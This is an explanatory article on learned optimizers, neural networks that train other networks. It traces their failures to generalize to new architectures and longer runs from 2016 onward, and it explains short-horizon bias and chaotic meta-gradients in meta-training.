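# How learned optimizers fail outside the tasks they were meta-trained on

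## What a learned optimizer is

A learned optimizer is a small neural network that trains other neural networks. It replaces a hand-written update rule such as Adam, the usual choice for large models, and computes how much to change each weight of the network being trained at every step. Researchers train the optimizer itself on many example training runs. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) gave the idea its modern form, and *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) scaled it up with about four thousand TPU-months of computation (a TPU is Google's machine-learning chip). Learned optimizers are still rare in practice, which *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) attributes to the cost of training them and how often they fail on tasks unlike their training examples.

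### From a formula to a function

Training a network means lowering its loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of data. Write $\phi^t$ for the network's weights after $t$ steps and $\ell_t(\phi^t)$ for the loss on the batch at step $t$. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves every weight a little way against its gradient:

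$$\phi^{t+1} = \phi^t - \alpha \nabla \ell_t(\phi^t)$$

The number $\alpha$ is the step size, or learning rate, and a person usually picks it. If the gradient for some weight is 3 and $\alpha$ is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.03.

Metz and colleagues rewrite the subtracted term as a function, $U_{\text{SGD}}(g; \alpha) = \alpha g$, where $g$ is the gradient. Nothing obliges that function to be a multiplication. A learned optimizer puts a neural network in its place, $U(g, \ldots; \theta)$, whose own weights $\theta$ do the job that $\alpha$ did alone. The dots stand for whatever else is available during training: the current value of the weight, the loss, running averages of past gradients, the fraction of the run already completed. (Andrychowicz and colleagues use the two letters the other way round, which is a trap for anyone reading the papers side by side.)

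Adam already keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and it has a few constants that users tune. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers*, therefore see "no formal difference" between tuning such constants and training a learned optimizer. The practical difference is the number of values to find. For NAdamW, a more elaborate variant of Adam, they searched over eight constants with a thousand random trials per task. Their own learned optimizer has 197 weights, too many for random search to work well, so they used methods that follow an estimated slope.

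Those 197 weights make up a network with four hidden units. Its input is 39 numbers about a single weight of the network being trained, and its output is two numbers, a direction $d$ and a magnitude $m$. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) give the update to that weight as $\lambda_1 d\, e^{\lambda_2 m}$. Both constants are usually fixed at 0.001, which keeps the first steps small.

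### Two loops and a score

The optimizee is the network that the optimizer trains. Inner training is one training run of an optimizee, from its starting weights $\phi^0$ to its final weights $\phi^N$, and $N$ is the run's horizon. Inner training changes $\phi$ but not $\theta$.

Meta-training is the outer loop that adjusts the optimizer's parameters $\theta$. Each round starts with a task, which consists of an architecture with starting weights, a data source and a loss function. The current optimizer trains the optimizee for $N$ steps, and the meta-training program scores the run. The program then estimates the meta-gradient, which is how the score would change with $\theta$. It can do this by differentiating through the whole run or by comparing runs under small random changes to $\theta$. It uses the estimate to adjust $\theta$, discards the optimizee and draws another task. The meta-training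 distribution is the range of tasks and run lengths the program draws from.

That distribution can be tiny. Moudgil and colleagues used four tasks, each training a small network to classify images shrunk to 8×8 pixels, with runs of 100 to 2,000 steps, and finished meta-training in 4.5 GPU-hours. To save computation, they adjusted $\theta$ after every 50 inner steps instead of waiting for a run to end, so the two loops are not perfectly nested during meta-training. In use, the loops are fully separate, because the user receives a frozen $\theta$ and runs only the inner loop. If the updates go badly on the user's network, nothing corrects $\theta$. The rule can still respond to trouble, since its inputs include the gradient history and sometimes the loss, but only in ways that $\theta$ already encodes.

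The score is the meta-objective, and it has two common forms. One is the loss at the end of the run, averaged over tasks:

$$L_{\text{final}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\ell_N(\phi^N)\right]$$

The other is the loss averaged over the run as well:

$$L_{\text{avg}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ell_t(\phi^t)\right]$$

In both, $\phi^t$ depends on $\theta$, because the optimizer produced it.

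Average loss and final loss can rank the same two optimizers in opposite orders. Suppose one optimizer yields losses of 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 over a four-step run, and another yields 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The first has the better average (0.325 against 0.575), but the second has the better final loss. Andrychowicz and colleagues cared about the final loss but trained on the sum over the run, because a score that counts only the last step provides very little gradient information from the earlier steps. VeLO's meta-objective is the final loss. Its developers found that this led to lower losses than averaging would, but the loss may plateau or even rise for a while mid-run. Moudgil and colleagues went back to the average.

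### Why it runs on any network, and why that is not enough

A modern network has millions or billions of weights, and a single function that took in all their gradients at once would be enormous and would fit only one architecture. Andrychowicz and colleagues avoided this by applying one small network to each weight separately. Every copy has the same $\theta$. What differs from one optimizee weight to the next is the copy's memory of past gradients, much as Adam applies one formula everywhere but keeps separate running averages. An optimizee with ten million weights therefore needs ten million evaluations of the same small function per step, and one with twenty million needs twice as many. The function itself doesn't change. (VeLO adds a second network that works on whole blocks of weights, and it too makes as many copies as the optimizee has blocks.)

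So the program will run on almost anything, but its updates may not be any good, because an output that works in a small network can have a very different effect in a larger one. Suppose a unit adds up its weighted inputs, every input equals 1, and the optimizer raises every incoming weight by 0.001. The unit's total rises by 0.128 if it has 128 inputs, but by about 8.2 if it has 8,192.

A learned optimizer can run without any error message and still fail to train the model. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) describes sweeps in which a learned optimizer trained simple image classifiers of varying width and batch size, including values outside its meta-training range. It still matched Adam with the best of eight learning rates somewhat outside that range. Further out, on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, it diverged, meaning that the loss grew instead of shrinking.

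### Two kinds of generalization

Meta-generalization is how well a learned optimizer performs on tasks outside its meta-training. *μLO* (Thérien, Joseph and colleagues, 2024) points out that a change in width (the number of units in a layer), depth (the number of layers) or the length of the training run can be enough to spoil performance. Depth matters because an error in one layer's update passes through all the layers after it. In a longer run, small errors accumulate, and an optimizer that takes elapsed time as an input will receive values that never occurred in meta-training.

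A new training run can also differ from the meta-training runs along two axes that a single number doesn't capture. The first is the kind of task, as when an optimizer meta-trained on labelled images has to train a language model or an agent that learns from rewards. The second is the starting weights. Meta-training normally starts each run from random weights, but in practice people often start from an already trained network, and VeLO has trouble with this even when the architecture is familiar. A run can also differ along more than one axis at once, since a larger model is usually trained for longer.

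A learned optimizer can be said to fail when a run diverges or when it ends with a slightly worse loss than Adam's, and these problems probably call for different remedies. *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization* (2022) groups divergence and poor performance together as a primary limitation on applying learned optimizers. The VeLO developers counted as a failure any task on which VeLO, which gets no tuning, was not comparable to a tuned conventional optimizer. *A Probabilistic Framework for Learnable Optimization Algorithms* (2024) argues that generalization to new problems is always relative to a chosen performance measure. For example, an optimizer meta-trained for final loss may look poor on an unseen task simply because someone stopped the run halfway.

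Longer meta-training can make a learned optimizer worse on other tasks. Metz, Freeman and colleagues meta-trained their 197-weight optimizer on one small clothing-image classifier and regularly tested it on a different network with different images. At first it improved on both tasks and beat the hand-designed optimizers on both. With more meta-training, it kept improving on the clothing task but got worse on the other. The same thing can happen to hand-designed rules, although they have far fewer numbers to fit and users expect to retune them for each job. When the researchers tuned NAdamW on the clothing task with larger and larger search budgets, the chosen constants worked less well on two of four other tasks, but the gains carried over to the other two.

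Ordinary generalization is the *optimizee's* performance on data that it did not train on. *Learning to Generalize Provably in Learning to Optimize* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this optimizee generalization and distinguishes it from optimizer generalization, which concerns the training loss that an optimizer reaches on unseen optimizees. A classifier that memorizes its training images and misclassifies new ones has failed at optimizee generalization, even if its optimizer performed well on the meta-objective.

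A learned optimizer can do badly on unseen data even when the task is familiar, and it can fail on an unfamiliar task for reasons unrelated to unseen data. In *Guarantees for Tuning the Step Size using a Learning-to-Learn Approach* (2020), Wang, Yuan and colleagues studied line-fitting problems that all came from one distribution, so no task was unfamiliar. When the data were noisy and had fewer examples than unknowns, a step size selected for low training loss did much worse on new data than one selected on held-out examples. With plenty of data, selecting on training loss was fine. Huang and colleagues found a similar problem at a much larger scale. They meta-trained on networks with a single layer of 32 units and then trained standard image models on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Under the image distortions that suited AdamW (Adam with a term that shrinks the weights),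 their learned optimizers tended to overfit, and stronger distortions fixed much of the problem. When a run diverges, by contrast, the training loss never comes down, so the failure is not one of generalizing to unseen data.

Thérien and colleagues consider overfitting the best studied of these difficulties, since the remedies for it carry over from conventional training. They think generalizing to unseen tasks is the least understood. Most experiments on meta-generalization report training loss to separate this problem from overfitting.

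### A learned optimizer with one weight

The smallest learned optimizer has a single learned number. Wang and colleagues analyse this case: the update is $U(g; \theta) = \theta g$, which is plain gradient descent with a step size found by meta-training. Let the optimizee also have a single weight $w$, with loss $\frac{1}{2}hw^2$. The minimum is at $w = 0$, and $h$ is the curvature, which says how steeply the valley's sides rise. The gradient is $hw$, so one step gives

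$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \theta h w_t = (1 - \theta h)\,w_t$$

Every step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \theta h$.

If we meta-train on curvature 1 only, the best choice is $\theta = 1$, because the factor is then zero and a single step lands on the minimum. This choice minimizes both final loss and average loss, for any horizon and any starting point. If we then freeze $\theta = 1$ and apply it to a valley of curvature 10, the factor becomes $1 - 10 = -9$.

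| Step | $w$ at curvature 1 | Loss | $w$ at curvature 10 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −9 | 405 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 81 | 32,805 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −729 | 2,657,205 |

Each step points in the right direction but is 10 times too long, because the step size times the curvature is 10. The distance to the minimum shrinks only if $1 - \theta h$ lies between −1 and 1, so gradient descent diverges once that product exceeds 2. In a flatter valley, the same step size converges, but slowly. At curvature 0.1 the factor is 0.9, and the optimizer needs 44 steps to cover 99% of a distance that a step size of 10 would cover in one.

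Adding curvature 10 to the meta-training distribution helps somewhat. For long runs, the best compromise between the two valleys is $\theta = 2/11$, about 0.18, which multiplies the distance to the minimum by 9/11 at every step in both. The optimizer now needs 23 steps instead of one to get 99% of the way at curvature 1, and it diverges at any curvature above 11, just outside the meta-training range. The length of the meta-training runs also affects which unseen tasks are safe, even with the same two valleys. If the runs last only one step and start from the same $w$, minimizing the final loss gives $\theta$ of about 0.10 instead, and the curvature limit rises to nearly 20.

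Real networks have a curvature for every direction in the space of their weights, and the largest curvature limits the step size. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with curvatures of 20 and 1. A step size of 0.09 converges in both directions, while 0.11 diverges in the direction with curvature 20 and converges in the other. The paper also reports that curvature can change during training. In one image network trained with vanishingly small steps, the largest curvature rose from 6.3 to more than 2,200 in a single run.

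The same experiments show that the toy example is too pessimistic about real networks. When ordinary gradient descent, computed on the full dataset, pushes a network past the threshold, the loss spikes but training usually recovers. The curvature stops rising and hovers just above 2 divided by the step size, and the loss keeps falling over longer stretches, though unevenly. This result holds for gradient descent with and without momentum. It doesn't establish that a learned $U$ would also recover, because its response to a spike depends on the $\theta$ that meta-training produced.

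## First failures on new networks and longer runs, 2016 to 2017

Andrychowicz and colleagues cited the No Free Lunch theorems, which show that in combinatorial problems no algorithm beats random search on average, and concluded that an optimizer can only improve by exploiting the structure of some class of problems. So they meta-trained a separate optimizer for each class and tested how far each one generalized. Two papers from 2017 started from the cases where these optimizers failed.

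### The 2016 recurrent optimizer

The optimizer was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next. It had two layers of 20 units, and its only input from the optimizee was the gradient of the weight it was updating. Gradients in different layers can differ by orders of magnitude, so the researchers split each gradient into its sign and the logarithm of its size.

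In the most relevant experiment, the optimizee was a small classifier for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. It had one hidden layer of 20 units with a sigmoid activation function, which turns each unit's weighted total into an output between 0 and 1. Meta-training used only this network, and the runs differed only in their starting weights and batches of images. Each run lasted 100 steps. The program computed each meta-gradient over a 20-step stretch of inner training, called an unroll.

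On this task the LSTM clearly beat Adam and three other standard optimizers, all with tuned learning rates. It stayed ahead when the researchers doubled the hidden layer to 40 units, added a second hidden layer, or extended the run to 200 steps. But it failed when they replaced the sigmoid with a ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The only explanation in the paper is that the new activation made the training dynamics too different.

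Lv, Jiang and Li (2017), in *Learning Gradient Descent*, rebuilt this optimizer and put numbers on the failure. They kept the digit classifier and changed only its activation function, with 100 runs behind each figure:

| Activation | Loss with Adam | Loss with the 2016 LSTM optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid (used in meta-training) | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Tanh | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| ReLU | 0.28 | 1.05 |
| ELU | 0.26 | 13.51 |

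Giving all ten digits equal probability yields a loss of about 2.3, so the optimizee learned something with ReLU and tanh, though much less than it did with Adam. With ELU (a smoothed relative of ReLU), it ended up far worse than guessing. Gradient size may be part of the cause. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4 and the slopes of the other three reach 1, so the gradients passing back through the hidden layer tend to be larger than any the LSTM received in meta-training. But gradient size can't fully explain the results, since three functions with the same maximum slope gave losses from 0.50 to 13.51.

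The 200-step test was also too short to reveal a later failure. In the rerun, the LSTM could no longer reduce the loss after about 400 steps, and the loss then rose steeply. NIPS (2016), the conference that accepted the original paper, published the reviews. One reviewer noted that a 100-step run covers only a fifth of the MNIST training images and said that if the method didn't work over longer runs, the paper should show that too. Another objected that users would have to retrain the optimizer after a change as simple as a new activation function.

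Some of the other 2016 tests went well. One optimizer learned to restyle photographs by adjusting the image's pixels instead of a network's weights. It was meta-trained on a single artistic style and 64×64 images, but it still beat the standard optimizers on a new style at 128×128, where it had to adjust 49,152 numbers instead of 12,288. Andrychowicz and colleagues wrote of "a remarkable degree of transfer", which seems fair for this task.

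A larger classifier for the CIFAR-10 photographs was harder to train. It had convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image, followed by fully connected ones. A single LSTM could not optimize both kinds of layer, so the researchers used one for each. This worked when meta-training included such a network. But when Lv and colleagues meta-trained the 2016 design on only the digit classifier, it failed on all three convolutional networks they tried.

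### A hierarchy trained on synthetic problems

In *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize*, Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017) tried to fix both weaknesses while keeping the optimizer's overhead low enough for large networks. Their optimizer has three levels of recurrent network. At the bottom, a "Parameter RNN" with 10 hidden units runs once for every weight. Above it, a "Tensor RNN" with 20 units runs once for every block of weights, such as one layer's matrix. It receives the average state of the Parameter RNNs in its block and sends a signal back to all of them. A single "Global RNN" at the top coordinates the blocks in the same way. The upper levels have few copies and keep track of the problem as a whole, so the per-weight network can stay tiny.

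The new optimizer also replaced the 2016 LSTM's input, a preprocessed version of the raw gradient, with running averages of the gradient divided by a running estimate of their typical size, much as in Adam. Multiplying the loss by 1,000 multiplies both the average and the estimate by 1,000, so the input stays the same. Wichrowska and colleagues supplied these averages over several timescales so that the network could distinguish a steady slope from noise.

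This optimizer outputs a change relative to its recent step length, because an optimizer that outputs step lengths directly can memorize the ones that worked in meta-training. Each meta-training run began with a random step length between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-2}$. The network never received that value as an input, so it had to infer from the gradients whether its steps were too long or too short.

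The meta-training set contained no neural networks at all. It consisted of small artificial problems, each chosen to reproduce some difficulty of real training:

- two-dimensional test functions from the optimization literature, such as the curved valley of the Rosenbrock function
- quadratic bowls of various dimensions, and logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) on random data
- problems with noisy gradients
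- slow problems, including an oscillating valley whose minimum lies at infinity

Wichrowska and colleagues then made more problems from these by setting most of the gradient entries to zero, stretching some weights relative to others, raising the loss to a power, or joining several problems into one.

The run lengths were also random, with occasional very long runs. The distributions in the paper's appendix imply an average of about 12,750 steps, compared with 100 in 2016. The meta-objective was the average logarithm of the loss over the run, so a fall from 0.01 to 0.001 counts for as much as a fall from 1 to 0.1. This rewards an optimizer for continuing to reduce the loss late in a run as well as for reducing it quickly at the start.

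On small, simple convolutional and fully connected classifiers, the optimizer performed about as well as Adam, RMSProp and SGD with momentum, each at its best learning rate. The researchers also removed the optimizer's design features one at a time and repeated the meta-training. Each removal worsened performance on a small convolutional network.

They then tried Inception V3 and ResNet V2, two large image classifiers, on ImageNet. For the first 10,000 to 20,000 steps, the learned optimizer trained both stably and performed about as well as conventional optimizers tuned for the task. At batches of 800 images, that is roughly six to twelve passes through the dataset. Progress then stopped, and the loss rose again late in training. For Inception V3 it settled near 6.5, compared with about 6.9 for uniform guessing among ImageNet's thousand categories. The comparison is rough, because Inception's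 training loss usually includes extra terms, but it suggests the network lost most of what it had learned.

Runs of 10,000 or 20,000 steps were common in this optimizer's meta-training, but Wichrowska and colleagues observed that it often solved its small problems almost exactly early on, which left meta-training little to learn from the rest of the run. For the version they used on Inception V3, they added noise to the weights at every meta-training step, which in effect kept moving the solution it had to reach. The loss on Inception V3 still plateaued, and they left the problem to future work.

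### Random rescaling and convex terms

Lv and colleagues reused the 2016 setup, with the same digit classifier and 100-step runs, to examine what the LSTM had learned. They worried that, like the one-weight optimizer described earlier, it had learned only the step size that suited its meta-training task.

Their remedy, *random scaling*, changes the units in which the optimizee's weights are expressed. Before each meta-training run, the program draws a random positive number $c$ for every weight and replaces the loss $f(\theta)$, where $\theta$ now stands for the optimizee's weights, with

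$$f_c(\theta) = f(c\,\theta)$$

It also divides each starting weight by its $c$. The network therefore computes the same outputs as before and starts from the same loss, but the gradients and the distances both change. For a single weight with loss $\frac{1}{2}w^2$ that would have started at 1, the arithmetic is:

| $c$ | Starting weight | Gradient at the start | Step size that lands on the minimum |
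|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 |

A larger $c$ makes the gradient bigger and the distance to cover smaller, so the right step size shrinks with the square of $c$. Lv and colleagues drew $c$ from a range of about 0.05 to 20, over which the right step size varies by a factor of roughly 160,000. No single memorized value works across that whole range, so to score well the optimizer has to set its step size from how the gradients behave during the run.

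The second trick was to add a convex function, in this case a simple bowl, to the optimizee's loss:

$$F(\theta, x) = f(\theta) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - v_i)^2$$

The $x_i$ are 20 extra weights with random starting points, and the $v_i$ are random targets. The bowl is a second, easy problem that the same optimizer must solve at the same time, and it doesn't affect the gradients of the real network. Early in meta-training, an optimizer given only the network wandered aimlessly. With the bowl, it soon learned to move against the gradient, and since every weight uses the same rule, this helped on the network too. The main purpose of the bowl was to speed up meta-training. It would have added another fixed gradient scale for the optimizer to memorize, but Lv and colleagues applied random scaling to it as well.

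They combined the tricks with a new optimizer, RNNprop. Its LSTM receives two inputs per weight, the current gradient and its running average, both divided by Adam's estimate of the typical gradient size. This division removes the gradient's absolute size from the inputs. Random scaling is still useful because the distance to the minimum varies with $c$. The LSTM's output passes through a function that caps every step at 0.1.

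After meta-training on 100-step runs of the sigmoid network, RNNprop reached a slightly lower final loss than Adam with all four activation functions, including ELU (0.24 against 0.26). It performed about as well as tuned conventional optimizers for 2,000 steps. By 10,000 steps, a hundred times its meta-training length, its loss was falling more and more slowly, and some conventional optimizers had overtaken it. Adam finished ahead only with a learning rate between 0.004 and 0.01, a range Lv and colleagues call narrow, though an ordinary learning-rate search would probably find it.

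RNNprop had mixed results on other architectures. It beat the conventional optimizers on one of three convolutional networks and lost to the best conventional optimizer on the other two. When training small LSTMs to predict the next value of a noisy wave, it reached a loss of 0.55, compared with 0.62 for Adam, 0.54 for Adagrad, an older adaptive method, and 26.43 for the 2016 optimizer.

RNNprop differed from the 2016 optimizer in its inputs, its training tricks and its meta-objective (Lv and colleagues scored only the final loss), so the comparison alone doesn't show which change helped. Lv and colleagues also ran control experiments on the ReLU network for 1,000 steps, removing or adding components, and concluded that random scaling was the most effective trick. *Learning to Optimize* (2021), a survey of the field, describes random scaling as a special kind of data augmentation, since it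 makes new tasks from an old one much as flipping a photograph makes a new training image. Wichrowska and colleagues included a similar transformation among their synthetic problems, but Metz and colleagues cite Lv and colleagues for the weight rescaling in VeLO's meta-training.

*Learning to Optimize with Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) suggests that RNNprop can do well by passing its input straight through and learning little more than a learning rate, because its inputs are normalized and its update closely follows Adam's. Lv and colleagues had described the same property as an advantage, noting that RNNprop is equivalent to Adam if it outputs a constant times its averaged input. On a two-layer LSTM, RNNprop reached 0.28 against Adam's 0.44, a large gap if it was only copying Adam. But Adam had a fixed learning rate in that comparison, and a copy that had learned when to shorten its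 steps might do as well as RNNprop.

### The expected cure

These results encouraged the belief that learned optimizers failed on new networks because they had been meta-trained on too few kinds of task and given poorly chosen inputs. If so, more varied tasks and better input features would fix the problem. The evidence from 2017 supported this view. An optimizer meta-trained without any neural networks could train small ones, and random scaling combined with normalized inputs had reduced a loss from 13.51 to 0.24. Lv and colleagues expected "more elaborate designing" to bring further improvement.

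A direct test in 2020 supported the belief that meta-training on more tasks helps learned optimizers generalize. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* drew meta-training sets of different sizes from a pool of about 6,000 tasks and tested the resulting optimizers on tasks that were in none of the sets. Optimizers trained on small sets generalized poorly, and larger sets brought big and more consistent improvements.

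In *Training Stronger Baselines for Learning to Optimize*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) observed that most of the effort since 2016 had gone into more sophisticated architectures and richer inputs. They changed only the meta-training of the 2016 LSTM, lengthening the unrolls gradually and having it imitate conventional optimizers such as Adam part of the time. It then outperformed later, more complicated designs on a number of tasks. Some of the apparent defects in the optimizer's design had come from the way researchers trained it, including the bias that short unrolls introduce.

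## Short horizons and truncated gradients, 2018 to 2021

From 2018, groups at the University of Toronto and Google Brain traced part of learned optimizers' poor performance on long runs to meta-training. Two separate errors in meta-training can favour an optimizer that performs well early in a run but poorly by the end.

Short-horizon bias comes from the meta-objective. Meta-training that scores runs of 100 steps selects an optimizer for 100 steps, and a different one may be best for 10,000 steps. Truncation bias comes from the meta-gradient and can occur even when the score covers all 10,000 steps, because the program computes the meta-gradient on short segments and ignores how updates in one segment affect the loss in later ones. An exact meta-gradient would remove truncation bias but not short-horizon bias.

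Papers don't always distinguish short-horizon bias from truncation bias. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) treats the two terms as synonyms, while *Narrowing the Focus* (Kristiansen, Sandler and colleagues, 2024) lists short-horizon bias separately from the difficulty of computing meta-gradients over many steps.

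### A score measured too early

In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied this bias on a noisy quadratic, a bowl-shaped loss whose minimum shifts at random from step to step. The shifts imitate the noise from computing each gradient on a small batch of data.

Two weights are enough to show the effect. One has curvature 1 (the steep direction) and starts at 0, its best value. The other has curvature 0.01 (the flat direction) and starts at 10. Each contributes half its curvature times its squared distance from zero, so the loss starts at 0.5, all of it from the flat direction. For a weight $x$ with curvature $h$, the optimizer receives the gradient $h(x - \xi)$, where $\xi$ is random noise with mean zero and variance 0.2. One step of SGD with step size $\alpha$ then gives

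$$x_{t+1} = (1 - \alpha h)\,x_t + \alpha h\,\xi_t$$

The average position shrinks by the factor $1 - \alpha h$ at every step. The variance $v$ around that average follows

$$v_{t+1} = (1 - \alpha h)^2 v_t + 0.2\,(\alpha h)^2$$

where the first term is old noise dying away and the second is fresh noise. The expected loss in each direction is $h/2$ times the sum of $v$ and the squared average position.

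| Steps | Step size | Loss, steep direction | Loss, flat direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.495 | 0.498 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.476 | 0.509 |
| 500 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.184 | 0.189 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.003 | 0.037 |

After 5 steps, the small step size has a slightly lower loss, because the large one has already shaken the steep weight away from its minimum and has had little time to move the flat weight. The large step size has the lower loss from step 8, and after 500 steps its loss is about a fifth of the small one's. Meta-training over all constant step sizes would produce about 0.08 for 5-step runs and about 0.41 for 500-step runs.

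A schedule does better than either constant step size. With 480 steps at 0.5 followed by 20 at 0.1, the loss ends at about 0.010, because the noise in the steep direction dies away soon after the cut. Whenever the cut comes, it lowers the loss almost at once, but it also slows progress in the flat direction, and that effect takes hundreds of steps to appear. The loss over a short horizon therefore reflects the benefit of a cut but little of the harm.

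Without noise, the steep weight would stay at 0 and the larger step size would lead from the first step. Wu and colleagues also proved that noise does no harm if there is only one curvature. The best step size for plain SGD is then

$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{h} \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}[x_t^2]}{\mathbb{E}[x_t^2] + \sigma^2}$$

for every horizon, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $\xi$. A greedy schedule, which minimizes the loss one step ahead, is therefore also the best long-term plan. So the bias needs noise and unequal curvatures together, and most neural network training has both. These results concern a schedule fitted to a single problem, though. A learned optimizer has to serve many problems, and in the earlier one-weight example with two valleys, which had no noise at all, one-step runs already favoured a smaller $\theta$ than long runs did.

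The gap was larger on a noisy quadratic with 1,000 directions. Wu and colleagues optimized a schedule of step size and momentum for the loss at step 250, and it ended at a loss of 4.25. The greedy schedule ended at 63.86, worse than the best fixed setting (42.19). The optimized schedule kept the step size high for about 50 steps before starting to reduce it. During those steps, the loss in the steepest directions hardly fell. Wu and colleagues had to cap the step size in this experiment because otherwise the loss grew very large in the middle of the run under the optimized schedule.

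### The same bias in neural networks

Wu and colleagues then tuned a schedule for an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units. The step size followed

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha_0}{(1 + t/5000)^{\beta}}$$

and meta-training chose the starting value $\alpha_0$ and the decay exponent $\beta$ for horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. Short horizons favoured much faster decay. The values of $\beta$ for 100 and 20,000 steps differed by a factor of more than a hundred. When both schedules ran for 20,000 steps, the one chosen at 100 steps ended with a training loss over a thousand times higher. The differences in classification error were less dramatic, but the 100-step schedule left the network badly undertrained and the 1,000-step schedule had a noticeably worse test error than the longer ones.

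In a second experiment, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues adjusted the step size and momentum during training by looking 5 steps ahead. From widely different starting values, the step size soon fell so low that progress became very slow. They also tried to remove the noise by using a single batch of data for the whole look-ahead, but the step size then became very large and training became unstable.

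The objective is the likely cause, because the researchers computed unbiased meta-gradients and spent far more computation on meta-training than would be practical. They tuned only two numbers, whereas a learned optimizer has hundreds or thousands, but they argue that the bias could still affect learned optimizers because an update rule can contain a schedule without an explicit step size. Adagrad, for example, divides each gradient by a quantity that grows throughout the run. They also warn that careless meta-training can hide the bias, since the step size may get stuck at a value that happens to work, in which case better meta-training would make the results worse.

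The bias toward small steps would predict the 2017 RNNprop's slowdown on long runs, but it doesn't explain why the 2016 LSTM's loss rose so steeply.

Meta-training on longer runs is the obvious remedy, but meta-training can require thousands of updates to $\theta$, and each update over a full run requires at least one complete training run. Long runs also make the meta-gradient much harder to use.

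### Exploding meta-gradients

Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, explain this with an optimizer whose only parameter is a step size $\theta$. A small change in $\theta$ alters the optimizee's weights $\phi$ at every step, and each alteration carries over to the next step. Differentiating the SGD update gives

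$$\frac{d\phi^{t+1}}{d\theta} = (I - \theta H_t)\,\frac{d\phi^t}{d\theta} - g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient, $H_t$ is the Hessian (the matrix of curvatures) and $I$ is the identity matrix. The last term is the effect of $\theta$ on the current step. The term before it carries forward the sensitivity that built up earlier. Over a run of $T$ steps, the derivative of the final loss becomes

$$\frac{d\ell(\phi^T)}{d\theta} = -\sum_{i=0}^{T-1} g_T^{\top} P_i\, g_i, \qquad P_i = (I - \theta H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \theta H_{i+1})$$

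Here $g_T^{\top}$ is the final gradient written as a row, and $P_i$ is the product of one matrix factor for each update after step $i$. No updates follow the last one, so $P_{T-1} = I$. The first gradient, $g_0$, passes through $T-1$ of these factors. If the factors keep stretching some direction, the derivative grows exponentially with $T$. A stretch of 5% per step multiplies a small difference by 2.7 over 20 steps and by about $10^{21}$ over 1,000.

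The final loss can stay modest even where its slope with respect to an optimizer's settings is enormous. Metz and colleagues ran SGD with momentum from $w = -1.2$ on the one-weight loss $(w-4)(w-3)w^2$, which has a shallow minimum at 0 and a deeper one near 3.5. With low momentum, the weight settles at 0. With more momentum, it continues to the deeper minimum, and with still more, it swings back and forth before settling in one of the two. Near the momentum values where the outcome switches, a tiny change in momentum makes the final loss jump, so the slope there is enormous.

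A real network behaved in much the same way. The researchers trained a two-layer classifier with Adam for 40 steps at each of 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, keeping every source of randomness fixed. The learning rates differed by only about 1%, but the runs drifted apart and produced very different networks.

*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes this as chaos, the extreme sensitivity to small changes also found in weather models and physics simulations. Its analysis covers any repeated update, including one with running averages. It centers on the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in the current state affects the next one. For plain SGD, the Jacobian is the factor $I - \theta H_t$ above. When the Jacobian's largest eigenvalue typically has magnitude above 1, gradients through a long run can explode.

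They tested this on a learned optimizer that trained a small MNIST classifier on one fixed batch to eliminate randomness. Over short unrolls, the meta-objective changed smoothly with $\theta$. Over longer ones, it was smooth in some regions and jagged in others, where the variance of the meta-gradient grew exponentially with unroll length. But many random directions through $\theta$ gave flat, well-behaved curves, and the researchers chose the direction they plotted from ten candidates because it showed the instability well.

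Gradient clipping caps the size of a gradient but can't restore its direction once that is lost. *PIPPS* (2019), which described a "curse of chaos" in learned control, makes this point about gradients that have become random. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) reports an attempt to teach a simulated robot to walk by backpropagating through 400 time steps, in which no combination of clipping and learning rate gave a positive result.

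### What short segments leave out

The usual workaround was truncated backpropagation, which cuts the run into segments, treats the weights at the start of each segment as fixed, and differentiates only within the segment. This avoids the long products that explode, but the gradient then omits every effect of one segment's updates on later segments.

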